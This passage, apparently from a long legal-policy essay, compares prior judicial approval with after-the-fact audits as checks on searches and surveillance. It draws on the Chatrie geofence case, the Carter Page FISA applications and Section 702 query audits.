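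Alito thought the bank-records cases should have decided the matter. Chatrie had turned on an optional service, and police had learned about two hours of movements around a public place. Alito also complained that the ruling would not help Chatrie, because the officers had relied on a warrant in good faith. He added that the technique was already obsolete. In July 2025 Google had begun storing Location History on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data, but she accepted *Carpenter* and did not object to hearing the case. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of Alito's dissent that said the Court should not have taken the case.

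The justices did not decide whether the magistrate had done enough. They left the Fourth Circuit to determine whether the warrant met the requirements of probable cause and particularity at each stage. That court may also reconsider the good-faith exception, so the evidence could be admissible even if the warrant was invalid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third stages were unconstitutional, because officers could obtain more sensitive data without persuading a magistrate that they had grounds for it.

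### General warrants and writs of assistance

Finding the robber did not make the search legal. Kagan quoted an earlier decision's statement that "a search is not to be made legal by what it turns up," a principle older than the United States.

In 1763 a British secretary of state issued a general warrant, which named an offense but no suspect. It ordered his messengers to find whoever wrote, printed and published issue 45 of the newspaper *The North Briton*, which had attacked a speech by the king. The messengers arrested 49 people, including John Wilkes, a member of Parliament, and seized his papers. Wilkes had written the issue, but he sued, and a jury awarded him £1,000. The chief justice objected to letting messengers search any place they happened to suspect.

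Customs officers in the American colonies had a similar power under writs of assistance, which let them search any house for smuggled goods and stayed valid until six months after the king's death. Smuggling was common, so an officer who searched a merchant's warehouse might well find smuggled goods. When the lawyer James Otis challenged the writs in Boston in 1761, he told the court about an officer named Ware, who had searched a judge's house from attic to cellar after the judge summoned him over a minor offense. Otis lost the case, but the complaint that officers could choose their own targets helped shape the Fourth Amendment.

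Chatrie's lawyers compared the first stage of the Midlothian search to a general warrant, but the comparison seems stronger for the later stages. At the first stage, the magistrate had approved a place, an hour and a particular crime, and the officers could not single anyone out. Afterwards, they chose individuals for closer examination. They seem to have chosen sensibly, as did the messengers who arrested Wilkes under a general warrant, but in both cases nobody outside the investigation had approved the standards for choosing.

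### How many people police may examine for one robbery

The two sides in *Chatrie* disagree about what police must have probable cause to believe. The government says it is enough that Google's database probably held information that would help solve the crime. On that view the application was strong, because the robber seemed to be using a phone. The application looks weaker if police need grounds to suspect each person whose data they examine. If one of the 19 users was the robber, the average chance that any given user was the robber was about 5 percent at the first stage, 11 percent at the second and 33 percent at the third. More accurate data would not show which view is right, because the two sides could still disagree even if they accepted that Google had located all 19 phones perfectly.

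The size of the circle raises a similar problem. Suppose auditors studied 100 past robberies and found that a circle with a 75-meter radius contained the robber's phone in 50 cases, along with an average of 5 bystanders' phones (all figures here are invented). A 150-meter radius captured the robber's phone in 60 cases, with an average of 20 bystanders' phones, and a 300-meter radius captured it in 65 cases, with an average of 80. Moving from the smallest circle to the middle one would find 10 more robbers and expose 1,500 more bystanders, or 150 for each extra robber. Moving from the middle circle to the largest would find 5 more robbers and expose 6,000 more bystanders, or 1,200 for each extra robber.

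Real figures like these would be very useful. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, yet Kagan noted that it was uncertain how often the technique worked. An audit could measure that and check whether officers narrowed their lists. But it could not establish whether finding one more robber justifies examining 150 strangers, or 1,200. That depends on how serious the crime is and how much it matters when police look at an innocent person's movements. Someone might accept examining 1,200 strangers to find a kidnapped child but refuse 150 to find a shoplifter. The count also leaves out what the strangers were doing, and examining twenty people at a psychiatric clinic invades their privacy more than examining twenty people at a gas station.

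Location records without names are much less likely to harm anyone at the first stage, when police see only a few positions near a credit union, than once officers can follow a phone home. And if police can easily list everyone who came near a political rally, some people may stay away even if no officer ever misidentifies anyone.

A magistrate has no special expertise in weighing these harms, but can at least insist that somebody consider them. The Virginia magistrate could have asked why the circle had to include the church, or told the officers to return with reasons for each phone they wanted to follow. The robbery was 25 days old, so another visit would have done little harm to the investigation. Berman's *Digital Searches, the Fourth Amendment, and the Magistrates' Revolt* describes magistrate judges who have begun to write such conditions into their warrants, limiting how investigators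 may search a seized hard drive or phone.

### Numerical limits set by a legislature

If the acceptable number of bystanders is a value judgment, a legislature may have a better claim to make it than a single magistrate. A statute could cap the radius, the hours and the number of people for each type of crime, and software could then reject any request that exceeded them. Alito's dissent supports giving legislatures this role. He argued that they have the main responsibility for regulating new investigative methods, and that even after the Court began protecting expectations of privacy in 1967, it was reluctant to add constitutional rules where a reasonable scheme already existed.

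The proposal has advantages. Legislators debate in public and voters can remove them, and the same limits would apply whichever magistrate was on duty. In Midlothian, a cap of nine phones at the second stage would have blocked the request for all 19 without relying on Google. Enforcing a cap takes no judgment. On this point, software would have done better than the magistrate, who approved a warrant that set no cap.

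Officers could try to get around the caps. Kagan raised this problem when she rejected the government's argument that short searches need no warrant. She asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request one six-hour block of data and then a second block that starts half an hour after the first ends. Software could address this by logging every request in an investigation. A harder problem is that the program cannot count the phones in a circle until someone searches the database. Google could report only the total, but in Gorsuch's view the search begins when the government makes Google go through the data.

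Legislators setting caps also can't foresee everything that makes a place sensitive. They could list churches, clinics and schools, but they would probably miss the library room where a support group for alcoholics meets on Tuesdays. And a cap can be wider than a given investigation needs. If the law allowed 150 meters, officers would have little reason to ask for 50, even where 50 would be enough.

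Legislative approval would not be enough by itself, either. Parliament had authorized writs of assistance by statute. The Fourth Amendment binds legislatures as well as police, so a court would still have to decide whether the caps were reasonable. The proposal works well for setting outer limits, and it would have improved the Midlothian warrant. Within those limits, someone outside the investigation would still have to decide whether the crime justified searching the area requested.

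### Seizing ballots

A search can damage interests other than bystanders' privacy. On January 28, 2026, the FBI used a magistrate judge's warrant to seize over 600 boxes of 2020 election records from Fulton County, Georgia, according to *Pitts v. United States* (N.D. Ga. 2026). In February and March, Sheriff Chad Bianco of Riverside County, California, who was running for governor, obtained three warrants covering ballots and other records from a 2025 state election. The last warrant allowed his office to count the ballots by hand, which was unprecedented, according to *Search Warrants for Election Materials Get Their Day in Court* (Levitt, 2026).

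Before the November 2026 midterm elections, several groups wrote guidance in case police tried to seize ballots while officials were still counting them. *Search Warrants for Election Materials* (Grimm and Humerick, October 2026) points out that federal judges know search law well but rarely deal with the technical side of elections, and even more rarely with only one side present. The Fulton County affidavit, for instance, treated unsigned tapes from counting machines and absentee ballots without visible folds as evidence of misconduct. A judge unfamiliar with election offices would have trouble telling whether these were suspicious.

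Hasen and Wayment (2026), in *A Judicial Guide to Search Warrants Seeking Election Materials*, start with the usual questions about whether the search is legal and whether there is probable cause. But they also advise judges to consider:

- delaying the search until officials have certified the result and resolved any disputes;
- hearing from election officials first, when feasible;
- letting police take copies and leaving the originals where they are;
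- narrowing the search or dividing it into stages.

Hasen and Wayment's main concern is the chain of custody, the record of who has held the ballots and when. In a 2025 election in Hamtramck, Michigan, officials found 37 uncounted absentee ballots in a clerk's office and left them out of the count because of doubts about custody. The margin in the mayoral race was 11 votes. If police took thousands of ballots during a count, the same doubt could apply to all of them. Hasen and Wayment warn that a later audit usually cannot repair a serious break in the chain, because nobody can rule out that someone added, removed or altered ballots in the meantime. This would be true even if the police handled every ballot honestly.

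It is less clear that judges may refuse a warrant for such reasons. The federal rules require a magistrate judge to issue one if there is probable cause. Levitt replies that the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches even with probable cause, and that seizing ballots while results are pending would be unreasonable because police could inspect and copy them instead. His argument is persuasive when copies would serve the investigation equally well, but weaker if election officials are about to destroy the evidence. Hasen and Wayment quote both Levitt and the former prosecutor John Keller accepting that a federal warrant to seize the originals must be available in that case.

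Prior review did not prevent either of the 2026 seizures. Just Security's *The Last Check* (2026) argues that the Fulton County affidavit rested largely on debunked claims and identified no concrete evidence of a crime. The county later asked for its records back, but a judge refused. Levitt explains that the local standard required the county to prove "callous disregard" for constitutional rights as well as an invalid warrant. In Riverside, the activists who reported a miscount had said they did not believe it was criminal, and a mistaken count is not a crime. The California Supreme Court found that Bianco had violated the state elections code by seizing about 650,000 ballots (Yoon and Keith, *Resources for Judges Resolving Disputes Over Election Materials*, 2026), but by then he had held them for months.

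A judge who asked what crime the Riverside ballots would prove might have stopped that seizure without knowing anything about elections. Judges can get help with technical questions. In 2023, a federal court in Illinois was considering a warrant for a cell-site simulator, a device that makes nearby phones connect to it. The court had the government prepare a redacted copy of the application so that public defenders could submit arguments without learning sensitive details of the investigation.

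## The Carter Page wiretaps and the case for checking afterwards

In the Illinois case, public defenders could at least read a redacted application. When the FBI asks to wiretap a suspected foreign agent, usually nobody represents the target. Congress created a special court for these requests in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), after a Senate committee documented years of unconstitutional spying in the name of national security. Inspectors later reviewed some of the applications the court had approved, so we can compare what the judges caught with what the inspectors caught.

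### How the court approves a wiretap

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of federal judges who hear only from the government. They decide whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and is using or about to use the phone or account in question. They do not consider whether a search will find evidence of a crime. They can authorize surveillance of a US citizen or permanent resident for up to 90 days at a time.

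The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), an internal watchdog, describes the process in its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). An FBI case agent writes down the grounds for suspicion. After FBI supervisors and lawyers approve the request, a Justice Department lawyer drafts the application and usually sends the court an advance copy. The judge may ask questions. The FBI's director or deputy director must certify that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain the information, and the attorney general or a senior deputy must also approve the application. By then many people have read it, but nearly all of them depend on what the case agent told them.

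A criminal defendant can challenge an ordinary search warrant later, but targets of FISA wiretaps rarely learn of them, and opposing lawyers have generally had no chance to contest the orders.

The FBI therefore adopted its own accuracy rules, called the Woods Procedures, in 2001, after the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. The case agent must compile a file of documents supporting every factual statement in the application, and the agent and a supervisor must both sign a form confirming that they have checked it. FBI policy requires applications to be "scrupulously accurate".

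### Four orders against Carter Page

In August 2016 the FBI opened an investigation of Carter Page, who was then connected with Donald Trump's presidential campaign. It was part of a wider inquiry into whether people in the campaign were coordinating with Russia's efforts to interfere in the election. Agents discussed wiretapping Page that month, but government lawyers thought the FBI needed more evidence to show probable cause.

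On September 19 the agents received reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's ties to Russia. Steele accused Page of meeting secretly with powerful Russians and of acting as an intermediary in a "well-developed conspiracy". He had no first-hand knowledge and relied on one main contact, who collected information from other people. The agents went back to the lawyers the same day. A judge approved the first application in October, and three other judges approved renewals in January, April and June 2017. The surveillance lasted about 11 months.

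DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) found at least 17 significant errors or omissions. Seven were in the first application and reappeared in every renewal, and ten more appeared in the renewals.

One of the most serious concerned Page's relationship with another US agency. The FBI cited Page's contacts with Russian intelligence officers as grounds for suspicion, but did not tell the court that the other agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, that Page had told the agency about one of those officers, or that an employee there thought Page had been candid. Those facts might have made some of the contacts look less like spying and more like something Page was openly reporting to the US government.

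The FBI also told the court that Steele's earlier information had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". The agent who handled Steele told the inspectors that most of it was uncorroborated and that prosecutors had never used it in a criminal case. Later the FBI interviewed Steele's main contact, whose account contradicted key parts of the reports. In the last two renewals, the FBI told the court that this contact was "truthful and cooperative" but did not mention the contradictions.

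Before the final renewal, the FBI supervisor who had to swear to the application wanted a definite answer about whether Page had ever been a source for the other agency. An FBI lawyer asked the agency, inserted the words "not a source" into its emailed reply, and sent the altered version to the supervisor, who signed. The oath seems to have made the supervisor check the right fact before swearing, but it didn't stop the lawyer from altering the answer.

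The Justice Department later concluded that at least two of the four applications had not established probable cause. The inspectors found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the wiretap, but they received no satisfactory explanation for the errors.

### Why four judges missed the errors

The four judges who approved the wiretaps all relied on the FBI's account, so their approvals were not four independent checks. Rereading that account could not have revealed a fact that the FBI had left out. Comparing the four applications with software would have shown them to be consistent, because each contained the same mistakes.

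The judges could have demanded more evidence for the allegation that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election. It rested entirely on Steele's reports, and a footnote disclosed that the FBI suspected the person who hired Steele of wanting to discredit Trump's campaign. The FBI had nothing to corroborate Steele's specific claims about Page.

A judge's questions would have helped less with the omissions. The Justice Department lawyer who drafted the first application asked the case agent whether Page had a relationship with the other agency. The agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope", which contradicted information the FBI had received the month before. A judge who asked the same question would probably have got the same answer.

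Waiting would not have helped by itself either. In July 2018, about ten months after the surveillance ended, the Justice Department wrote to the court defending Steele's reporting. It cited the interview with Steele's main contact as corroboration, because the department's lawyers had no better information than the judges. The FBI still had not told them what the contact had said.

The inspectors succeeded because they could see the FBI's own records. They examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses, which is far more work than anyone could do for a typical warrant. They published their findings more than two years after the last wiretap on Page ended. They could not compel testimony from people outside the government, and two witnesses refused to speak to them. Audits can also contain errors. The blog emptywheel, in *The Inspector General Report on Carter Page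 Fails to Meet the Standard* (2019), agrees that the applications had significant errors but accuses the inspectors of making the same kinds of errors in their report.

### The audit of 29 other applications

The Page investigation was unusually prominent, so its errors might have been unusual too. To find out, the inspectors visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 applications to wiretap or search Americans, out of more than 700 from those offices over five years. For each factual statement in an application, they looked for a supporting document in the Woods file.

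Inspector General Michael Horowitz (2020) reported the first results in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. The FBI could not find the original files for four applications and did not know whether three of those files had ever existed. The other 25 applications all contained statements that their files contradicted or did not clearly support. They averaged about 20 such problems each, and one had about 65.

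The court then ordered the government to explain how serious the problems were. FBI lawyers rechecked the applications against all the FBI's records, and the Justice Department reported 209 errors in 27 of the 29. The department judged four material, meaning they could have influenced the decision on probable cause, but concluded that none had undermined it. In its final count, DOJ OIG identified another 209 statements whose support was missing from the Woods file but which the FBI eventually found elsewhere. In a wider inventory of more than 7,000 applications, at least 183 had missing or incomplete files.

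The department and the FBI emphasized how few errors were material. In the first 14 applications they had reviewed, the FBI counted about 2,651 factual statements. Of those, 64, or about 2.4 percent, were wrong or unsupported, and only one of these errors was material. Many were trivial, such as an agent quoting "will be ready" where the source had "I'll be ready". Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that the errors, unlike those in the Page case, could not plausibly have misled the court.

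The inspectors thought this reply minimized the problem. The FBI had said the non-material errors included misspelled words and slightly wrong dates, but 124 of the 201 it had reported by then were neither. One application stated that a target had returned from a country of concern to US counterintelligence, but the file showed a trip to a different continent. In one of the four material errors, an agent reported that a target had expressed support for an organization but left out that the target had said so to provoke a reaction from law enforcement.

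Lawfare's point is fair, but the audit was poorly suited to finding errors like those in the Page case. The inspectors started from statements in the application and looked for support, so they were not searching for important facts that the FBI had left out. Of the seven errors in the first Page application, this method would clearly have caught two: the inflated description of Steele's record, which the handling agent had never approved, and a claim about Steele's dealings with the press that a document in the file contradicted. Most of the others were omissions. The Woods Procedures also required agents to show only that they had reported an informant's allegation accurately, not that it was true, so an application based on false allegations could pass the audit with no errors found.

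The 29 applications also cannot show the whole program's error rate, because the inspectors selected them by judgment, not at random. The inspectors had planned to expand the sample and study renewals in depth, but the pandemic prevented it.

### Who checks, and with how much warning

The FBI and the Justice Department already had their own accuracy reviews. In the eight offices, 34 earlier reports on 42 applications had listed about 390 problems, none of which the reviewers had classed as material. Horowitz found that field offices learned in advance which application the reviewers would examine and had time to gather documents. The reviews could therefore show whether support existed, but not whether the agent had checked it before going to court. The department has since said its lawyers no longer plan to give advance notice of their regular reviews.

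DOJ OIG could not tell whether supervisors had read the files either, because the only evidence of their review was usually a signature, much like the approvals in Utah. Some field staff resented the exercise, and one office complained of pressure to create "picture perfect Woods binders". In 30 cases, field staff told the inspectors that something was not an error, but the Justice Department's lawyers later decided that it was. One field office dismissed an omission as "subjective" and immaterial, but the lawyers classed it as material.

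This supports Justice Jackson's worry about letting investigators judge their own evidence, though here the problem arose in an audit rather than a search. An auditor may repeat the investigators' mistakes if the auditor works for them or if they control what counts as a serious error. The inspectors worked in the same department as the FBI but were not part of the investigation, and they chose which files to read.

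The audit also depended on the court, even though the court had failed to spot the errors. The FBI had adopted the Woods Procedures because the court complained, and without them there would have been no files to inspect. After the 2019 report, the court appointed an outside lawyer, who found the FBI's planned reforms insufficient. This led to a change in July 2021, when field agents who know the case began swearing to applications in place of headquarters officials, who usually did not know it. The inspectors could only make recommendations, whereas the court could order the FBI to answer questions and had to approve its next wiretap.

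### The 2008 proposal to abolish prior approval

Eight years before the Page applications, a Harvard Law Review note called *Shifting the FISA Paradigm* proposed protecting civil liberties by ending the FISA court's prior approval of foreign intelligence surveillance. At the time, Congress was debating how much surveillance to allow without individual court orders.

The argument begins with how weak the review is. The judge hears only one side, cannot investigate the facts and has to act as both defense lawyer and neutral arbiter. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security. By 2006 the court had denied only five applications, and it approved 2,176 that year alone.

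According to the note, weak review can be worse than none. A court order suggests that an independent judge has looked closely at the case, so legislators, inspectors and the public may see less reason to examine it themselves. It also lets officials share the blame with the judge. An attorney general who personally approved an improper wiretap would be more exposed politically than one who could point to a judge's signature.

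The note recommends that, instead of requiring prior approval, Congress set public standards for surveillance and revise them often, perhaps every year or two. Inspectors general would review how agencies used their powers, and officials would have to report to Congress and testify under oath. Judges would still decide whether surveillance had been reasonable, but only afterwards, for example when prosecutors wanted to use the results at trial.

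The Page case supports much of the diagnosis. The judges could not test what the FBI told them, and an inspector general found the errors. But the judges' orders did not prevent that inquiry, and greater political exposure probably would not have prevented the surveillance. Stuart Evans, a senior Justice Department official, warned beforehand that the intelligence would probably not be worth the risk of later criticism for wiretapping someone so politically sensitive. FBI leaders considered his warning and went ahead. A defender of the note could reply that the FBI leaders might have checked Steele's claims more carefully if they had not had a judge's approval to rely on.

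The note concedes that the court may refuse few requests because officials hold back the weak ones, as Utah officers may also do. Government lawyers did so at least once with Page, declining to proceed in August 2016 for lack of probable cause. FBI lawyers also did not support a wiretap on another campaign adviser, George Papadopoulos. Neither decision appears in the court's statistics. The legal standard that a judge would apply kept the FBI from starting a wiretap for over a month, before any judge had seen an application.

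A bigger weakness is that political checks work best for people whom politicians care about. Page had been part of a presidential campaign, so members of Congress had strong reasons to ask what the FBI had done. The note acknowledges that surveillance often falls on immigrants and religious minorities, whom the political process may not protect, and it relies on later court review to protect them. But a court can help only if the government uses the surveillance in a legal proceeding or the target finds out about it otherwise, and most targets never do. Random audits would address this problem better, since inspectors would be as likely to draw an unknown person's file as a famous one's.

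### Deciding before anyone knows the result

A judge who rules on a search afterwards usually knows what the police found. People tend to think an outcome was more predictable once they know it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A judge who knows there was cocaine in the trunk may find the officer's reasons for opening it more convincing than they would have seemed before the search.

The law professors Bar-Gill and Friedman add in *Taking Warrants Seriously* (2012) that judges are reluctant to free someone who is plainly guilty. Judges who do so may also face political attacks. When federal judge Harold Baer Jr. suppressed a trunkful of cocaine and heroin in 1996, President Bill Clinton and his election opponent Bob Dole both attacked the decision. Bar-Gill and Friedman argue that judges often stretch the law to avoid such results, and that each exception makes the rules vaguer and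 the next exception easier to make.

The cases that judges see after a search are also a biased sample. Suppose police search 100 cars because the drivers seem nervous, and find drugs in 10. Only those 10 drivers have any evidence to suppress, so a judge who hears all their cases sees 10 successful searches and none of the 90 failures. A magistrate reviews warrant applications before the searches happen, so the results can't affect which applications the magistrate sees.

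Judges can resist these pressures. In the Burbank case, the trial judge and the appeals court found no probable cause even though police had discovered large quantities of drugs. An audit can also avoid most of the problem if the auditors draw cases from all searches and judge the grounds before they learn the outcome. For this to work, officers must record their reasons before they search. Otherwise an officer who found drugs could write a better explanation afterwards without the auditor knowing.

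Bar-Gill and Friedman accept this as a partial substitute. Where a warrant would be too slow or costly, they suggest that officers record their reasons aloud just before acting. Their case for warrants does not depend entirely on good magistrates, because they think officers who have to explain their reasons will sometimes realize that the reasons are poor. They cite social science research and the experience of Pittsburgh, where a court-supervised agreement required police to follow strict reporting rules. Searches fell sharply, and crime rates did not seem to change. But the Pittsburgh rules required reports, not a magistrate's approval, so the result supports good record-keeping at least as much as it supports warrants.

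The Page applications also show a limit to this benefit. FBI agents had to explain their suspicions at length, and they wrote a detailed case against Page that left out much of the evidence in his favor. Some told the inspectors they had not recognized its relevance. Writing down the reasons for a search may stop an officer who hasn't thought about them, but it is less likely to change the mind of a team already convinced. A form that also required the best evidence against the suspicion might help more.

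### Weak remedies after the search

Checking searches afterwards can still prevent bad ones if officers fear the consequences. Bar-Gill and Friedman argue that officers now have little to fear. Police departments reward arrests more than convictions, so when a court excludes evidence, the prosecutor bears most of the loss. Lawsuits rarely cost an officer anything, because immunity blocks many claims and employers usually pay the rest. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that school officials had violated a student's rights by strip-searching her for painkillers, but the officials owed no damages because the law had not been clear enough. In 1991 William Stuntz, another law professor, had already linked the survival of warrants to the failings of these remedies.

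Vague rules weaken the threat further. Bar-Gill and Friedman imagine a scale of care from 0 to 10, where officers do not know exactly what level a court will demand. If every level between 4 and 6 is equally likely, an officer who raises the level of care from 4 to 5 cuts the chance of breaking the rule from 100 to 50 percent. If the court might demand anything from 1 to 9, the same effort cuts the chance only from 62.5 to 50 percent, which may not seem worth the trouble. A clear rule that officers must get a warrant unless there is an emergency avoids much of this uncertainty, and courts can enforce it later without deciding how much care was enough.

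The same is true of audits. Nobody could seriously dispute that a Woods file was missing, but FBI staff and Justice Department lawyers disagreed about which errors mattered.

Bar-Gill and Friedman admit that the data are too thin to prove that warrants are worthwhile. Their argument about remedies is strongest for secret surveillance, because most targets never learn of it and so cannot sue or object. The note considered a proposal to let the court notify and compensate people whom the government had wrongly wiretapped, but rejected it, partly because judges would have to decide which disclosures threatened national security. Without some form of notice, an audit may improve later applications but does not help people who have already been wrongly wiretapped.

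### Which errors each check can catch

The Page case and the follow-up audit suggest that finding factual errors depends more on access to the underlying records than on when the check happens, although timing matters more for preventing harm.

| Error | Judge who reads only the application | Auditor who compares it with its file | Investigator with access to all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated grounds are too weak | Yes | Only if asked to judge the grounds | Yes |
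| A statement goes beyond its supporting document | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent left out a contrary fact | Only by asking and getting an honest answer | Only if the fact is in the file | Usually |
| Someone altered a document in the file | No | No | Yes, if the original survives |
| An informant lied | Seldom | No | Sometimes |

Only the judge in the first column normally acts before the surveillance begins, but the others could too. DOJ OIG recommended that the FBI consider having someone independent verify the Woods file during the application process. This is realistic because the FBI submitted only 3,399 applications concerning Americans in the five years to September 2019, or about 13 a week, compared with more than 200 warrant applications a week in Utah. The Justice Department began searching a sample of applications for omitted facts in May 2020, and its lawyers found the work slow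 but useful. A reviewer who did this before the judge decided could have found Page's history with the other agency in the FBI's own records. They could also have detected the altered email by comparing it with the agency's original reply, which the FBI lawyer had already forwarded to a Justice Department lawyer.

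## Audits in place of prior approval in Section 702 and Dutch intelligence law

In 2008, the year the Harvard note argued against requiring prior approval by the FISA court, Congress removed much of that requirement. Under Section 702, which it added to FISA that year, judges approve the rules of a surveillance program once a year but not the individual targets. The executive branch mostly checks itself, relying heavily on audits. The results are probably the best evidence on whether audits can replace a judge.

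### How Americans' messages get into the database

Section 702 lets intelligence agencies target foreigners outside the United States who are likely to have foreign intelligence information. The agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the targets' communications. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorizes this surveillance within approved limits for up to a year at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that there were 349,823 targets in 2025.

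The agencies may not target Americans (here, citizens and permanent residents). But when an American emails a target, the agencies collect the email with the rest of the target's messages. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *The need for FISA Section 702 reform is greater than ever* points out that the target need not be suspected of anything, so the exchange may be innocent.

The FBI receives the messages of only about 3 percent of the targets, those relevant to a full national security investigation. Its employees can search these messages by an American's name, phone number or email address. The search must be for foreign intelligence, be reasonably tailored to finding it, and rest on specific facts that make finding it reasonably likely. The FBI doesn't need probable cause or a judge's approval for the search. To collect the same American's messages directly, it would need a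 warrant or an order like those against Carter Page.

### What Congress chose instead of a warrant

The FBI broke its search rules on a large scale for years. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, for suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Users could run thousands of names at once under a single justification, so one bad decision produced thousands of violations.

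Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division found many of these violations in audits and reported them to the FISA court. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It also thought the FBI should make users write down why they were searching for an American, but the FBI let them pick a reason from a menu. In 2021 the court questioned whether a menu choice amounted to a written statement of facts, and the FBI replaced the menu with a text box in which users had to explain the search.

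One of the more useful changes was to the FBI's software, which from 2021 required users to opt in to searching Section 702 data. Previously, it had included that data in every search unless the user opted out, and some users had searched it without knowing.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted on an amendment to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. The vote was 212 to 212, and a tie meant that the amendment failed. Congress then renewed Section 702 for two years with a different set of checks:

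- An FBI supervisor or lawyer must approve each search for an American in advance, unless it could help avert a threat to life or serious injury.
- The FBI's deputy director must approve searches about elected officials, political candidates, political organizations and the news media.
- The user must write down the specific facts that justify the search before running it.
- The Justice Department must audit every search that the FBI labels as concerning an American, within 180 days.

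The law also banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime, and it required escalating penalties for employees who repeatedly broke the rules. Several of these checks were already FBI policy. The FBI went further than the law on one of them by allowing only lawyers, not other supervisors, to approve searches.

These rules reproduce some of what a magistrate does. The user has to give reasons before anyone knows what the search will find, which avoids the problem of hindsight, and a second FBI employee has to accept them. But in *Coolidge*, the Supreme Court rejected a warrant signed by the official in charge of the investigation. Although an FBI lawyer is further removed from the investigation than that official was, the lawyer still works for the agency that wants the information.

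### What the auditors found

The official count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain*. More than half of the fall came before the 2024 law, so the FBI's earlier reforms probably contributed to it.

Most of the remaining searches followed the rules. Between April 2024 and April 2025, the National Security Division reviewed about 9,089 searches labeled as concerning Americans and found 127 violations, or 1.4 percent.

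| What went wrong | Searches |
|---|---|
| No lawyer's approval | 49 |
| Mistyped search term | 37 |
| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 |
| Limits on the search not applied, or search too broad | 13 |
| Media search without the deputy director's approval | 7 |
| Inadequate written reasons | 3 |

About 50 of these mistakes happened when the user typed in the search. Prior approval by a judge would not have prevented them. A mistyped phone number can bring up a stranger's messages, and only someone who checks what the user entered will notice. Audits are clearly better than prior approval at catching this kind of error.

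The 18 searches with too few facts most resemble the mistakes a magistrate is meant to prevent. An FBI lawyer had presumably approved most of them, since the auditors counted missing approvals separately. This suggests that the auditors disagreed with the FBI's lawyers about the grounds for a search in roughly one in 500 cases. That rate is very low, but both groups were applying the FBI's search standard, which a search can meet even if no judge would find probable cause. The audit therefore cannot show how many of the 9,089 searches would have met a warrant requirement.

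The audits also seem to have changed behavior. FBI employees apparently fear them, although Bar-Gill and Friedman argued that police officers have little to fear from checks after a search. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the staff of this federal watchdog agency, the government partly attributed the fall in searches to the paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of professional reprisals for a mistake. The staff worried that the FBI might now miss threats because its employees avoid searches they should run.

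The fall in searches has at least two possible explanations. Employees may have given up only searches that had no good reason behind them, or they may have given up useful ones as well. The compliance rate would be much the same either way, because it covers only searches that were run. To tell the difference, auditors would have to look at investigations in which nobody searched and judge whether someone should have.

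### Searches that nobody logged

A third explanation is that some searches went uncounted. The FBI's main system had an "advanced filter function" that let a user select a target's phone number or email address, see a list of the people who had been in contact with it, and pick one of them to read that person's messages. Picking an American from the list did much the same thing as typing in their name, but the FBI did not treat it as a search. The National Security Division learned of the function in about August 2024 and concluded that using it counted as a search.

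The government has acknowledged that FBI employees probably followed none of the 2024 rules when they used the filter, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. If so, they obtained no approval and recorded no reasons, which left the auditors with nothing to review. The Justice Department shut the filter down in early 2025. The campaign group Demand Progress says that the government kept no audit trail, so nobody may ever know what the users looked at.

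On March 17, 2026, the FISA court renewed the Section 702 program for a year but objected to filter tools that agencies were still using. The court told the agencies to "re-engineer" the tools to comply with the rules for searches about Americans, according to administration talking points obtained by the New York Times and quoted in The American Prospect (2026). The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, says that the NSA and CIA reportedly had similar tools. The opinion is still secret, so these accounts may be incomplete.

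A compliance rate divides the violations auditors found by the searches they reviewed, so it leaves out unlogged searches, however many there were. Suppose FBI employees ran 3,000 unlogged filter searches for Americans (an invented number) in the year when auditors reviewed 9,089 logged ones and found 127 violations. If all 3,000 broke the rules because they lacked the required approval, the true violation rate was about 26 percent (3,127 out of 12,089), rather than 1.4 percent.

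Many of those violations might have been harmless. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told CyberScoop that most filter searches would apparently have been compliant, because they narrowed down material that the user had already reached through a compliant search. But he added that "we don't have the data". If all 3,000 filter searches had good grounds, the share of searches without them was 0.6 percent, made up of the 68 logged searches that failed the legal standard. If none did, the share was about 25 percent. Gerstell's argument makes the lower end of that range more likely, but an audit of the searches would still be needed to check it.

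To find mislabeled searches, the auditors examined about 11,165 that users had marked as not concerning Americans. They found 66 that did, or 0.6 percent, including 37 by one employee working from outdated guidance. This check was sensible because it did not rely on the users' own labels, but the filter searches were in neither group.

*Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet from March 2026, gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent for searches that the FBI identified and the National Security Division reviewed. Politicians and journalists can easily drop that qualification when they repeat the number.

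A better audit would use software to record every message that an employee opens in the database, however the employee reached it. Auditors could then look for a logged search behind each one. If someone opened an American's messages and no search matched, the auditors would know they had missed a route to those messages. This would still depend on engineers building the record properly, but not on employees or their managers deciding what counts as a search.

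### Who audits the auditors

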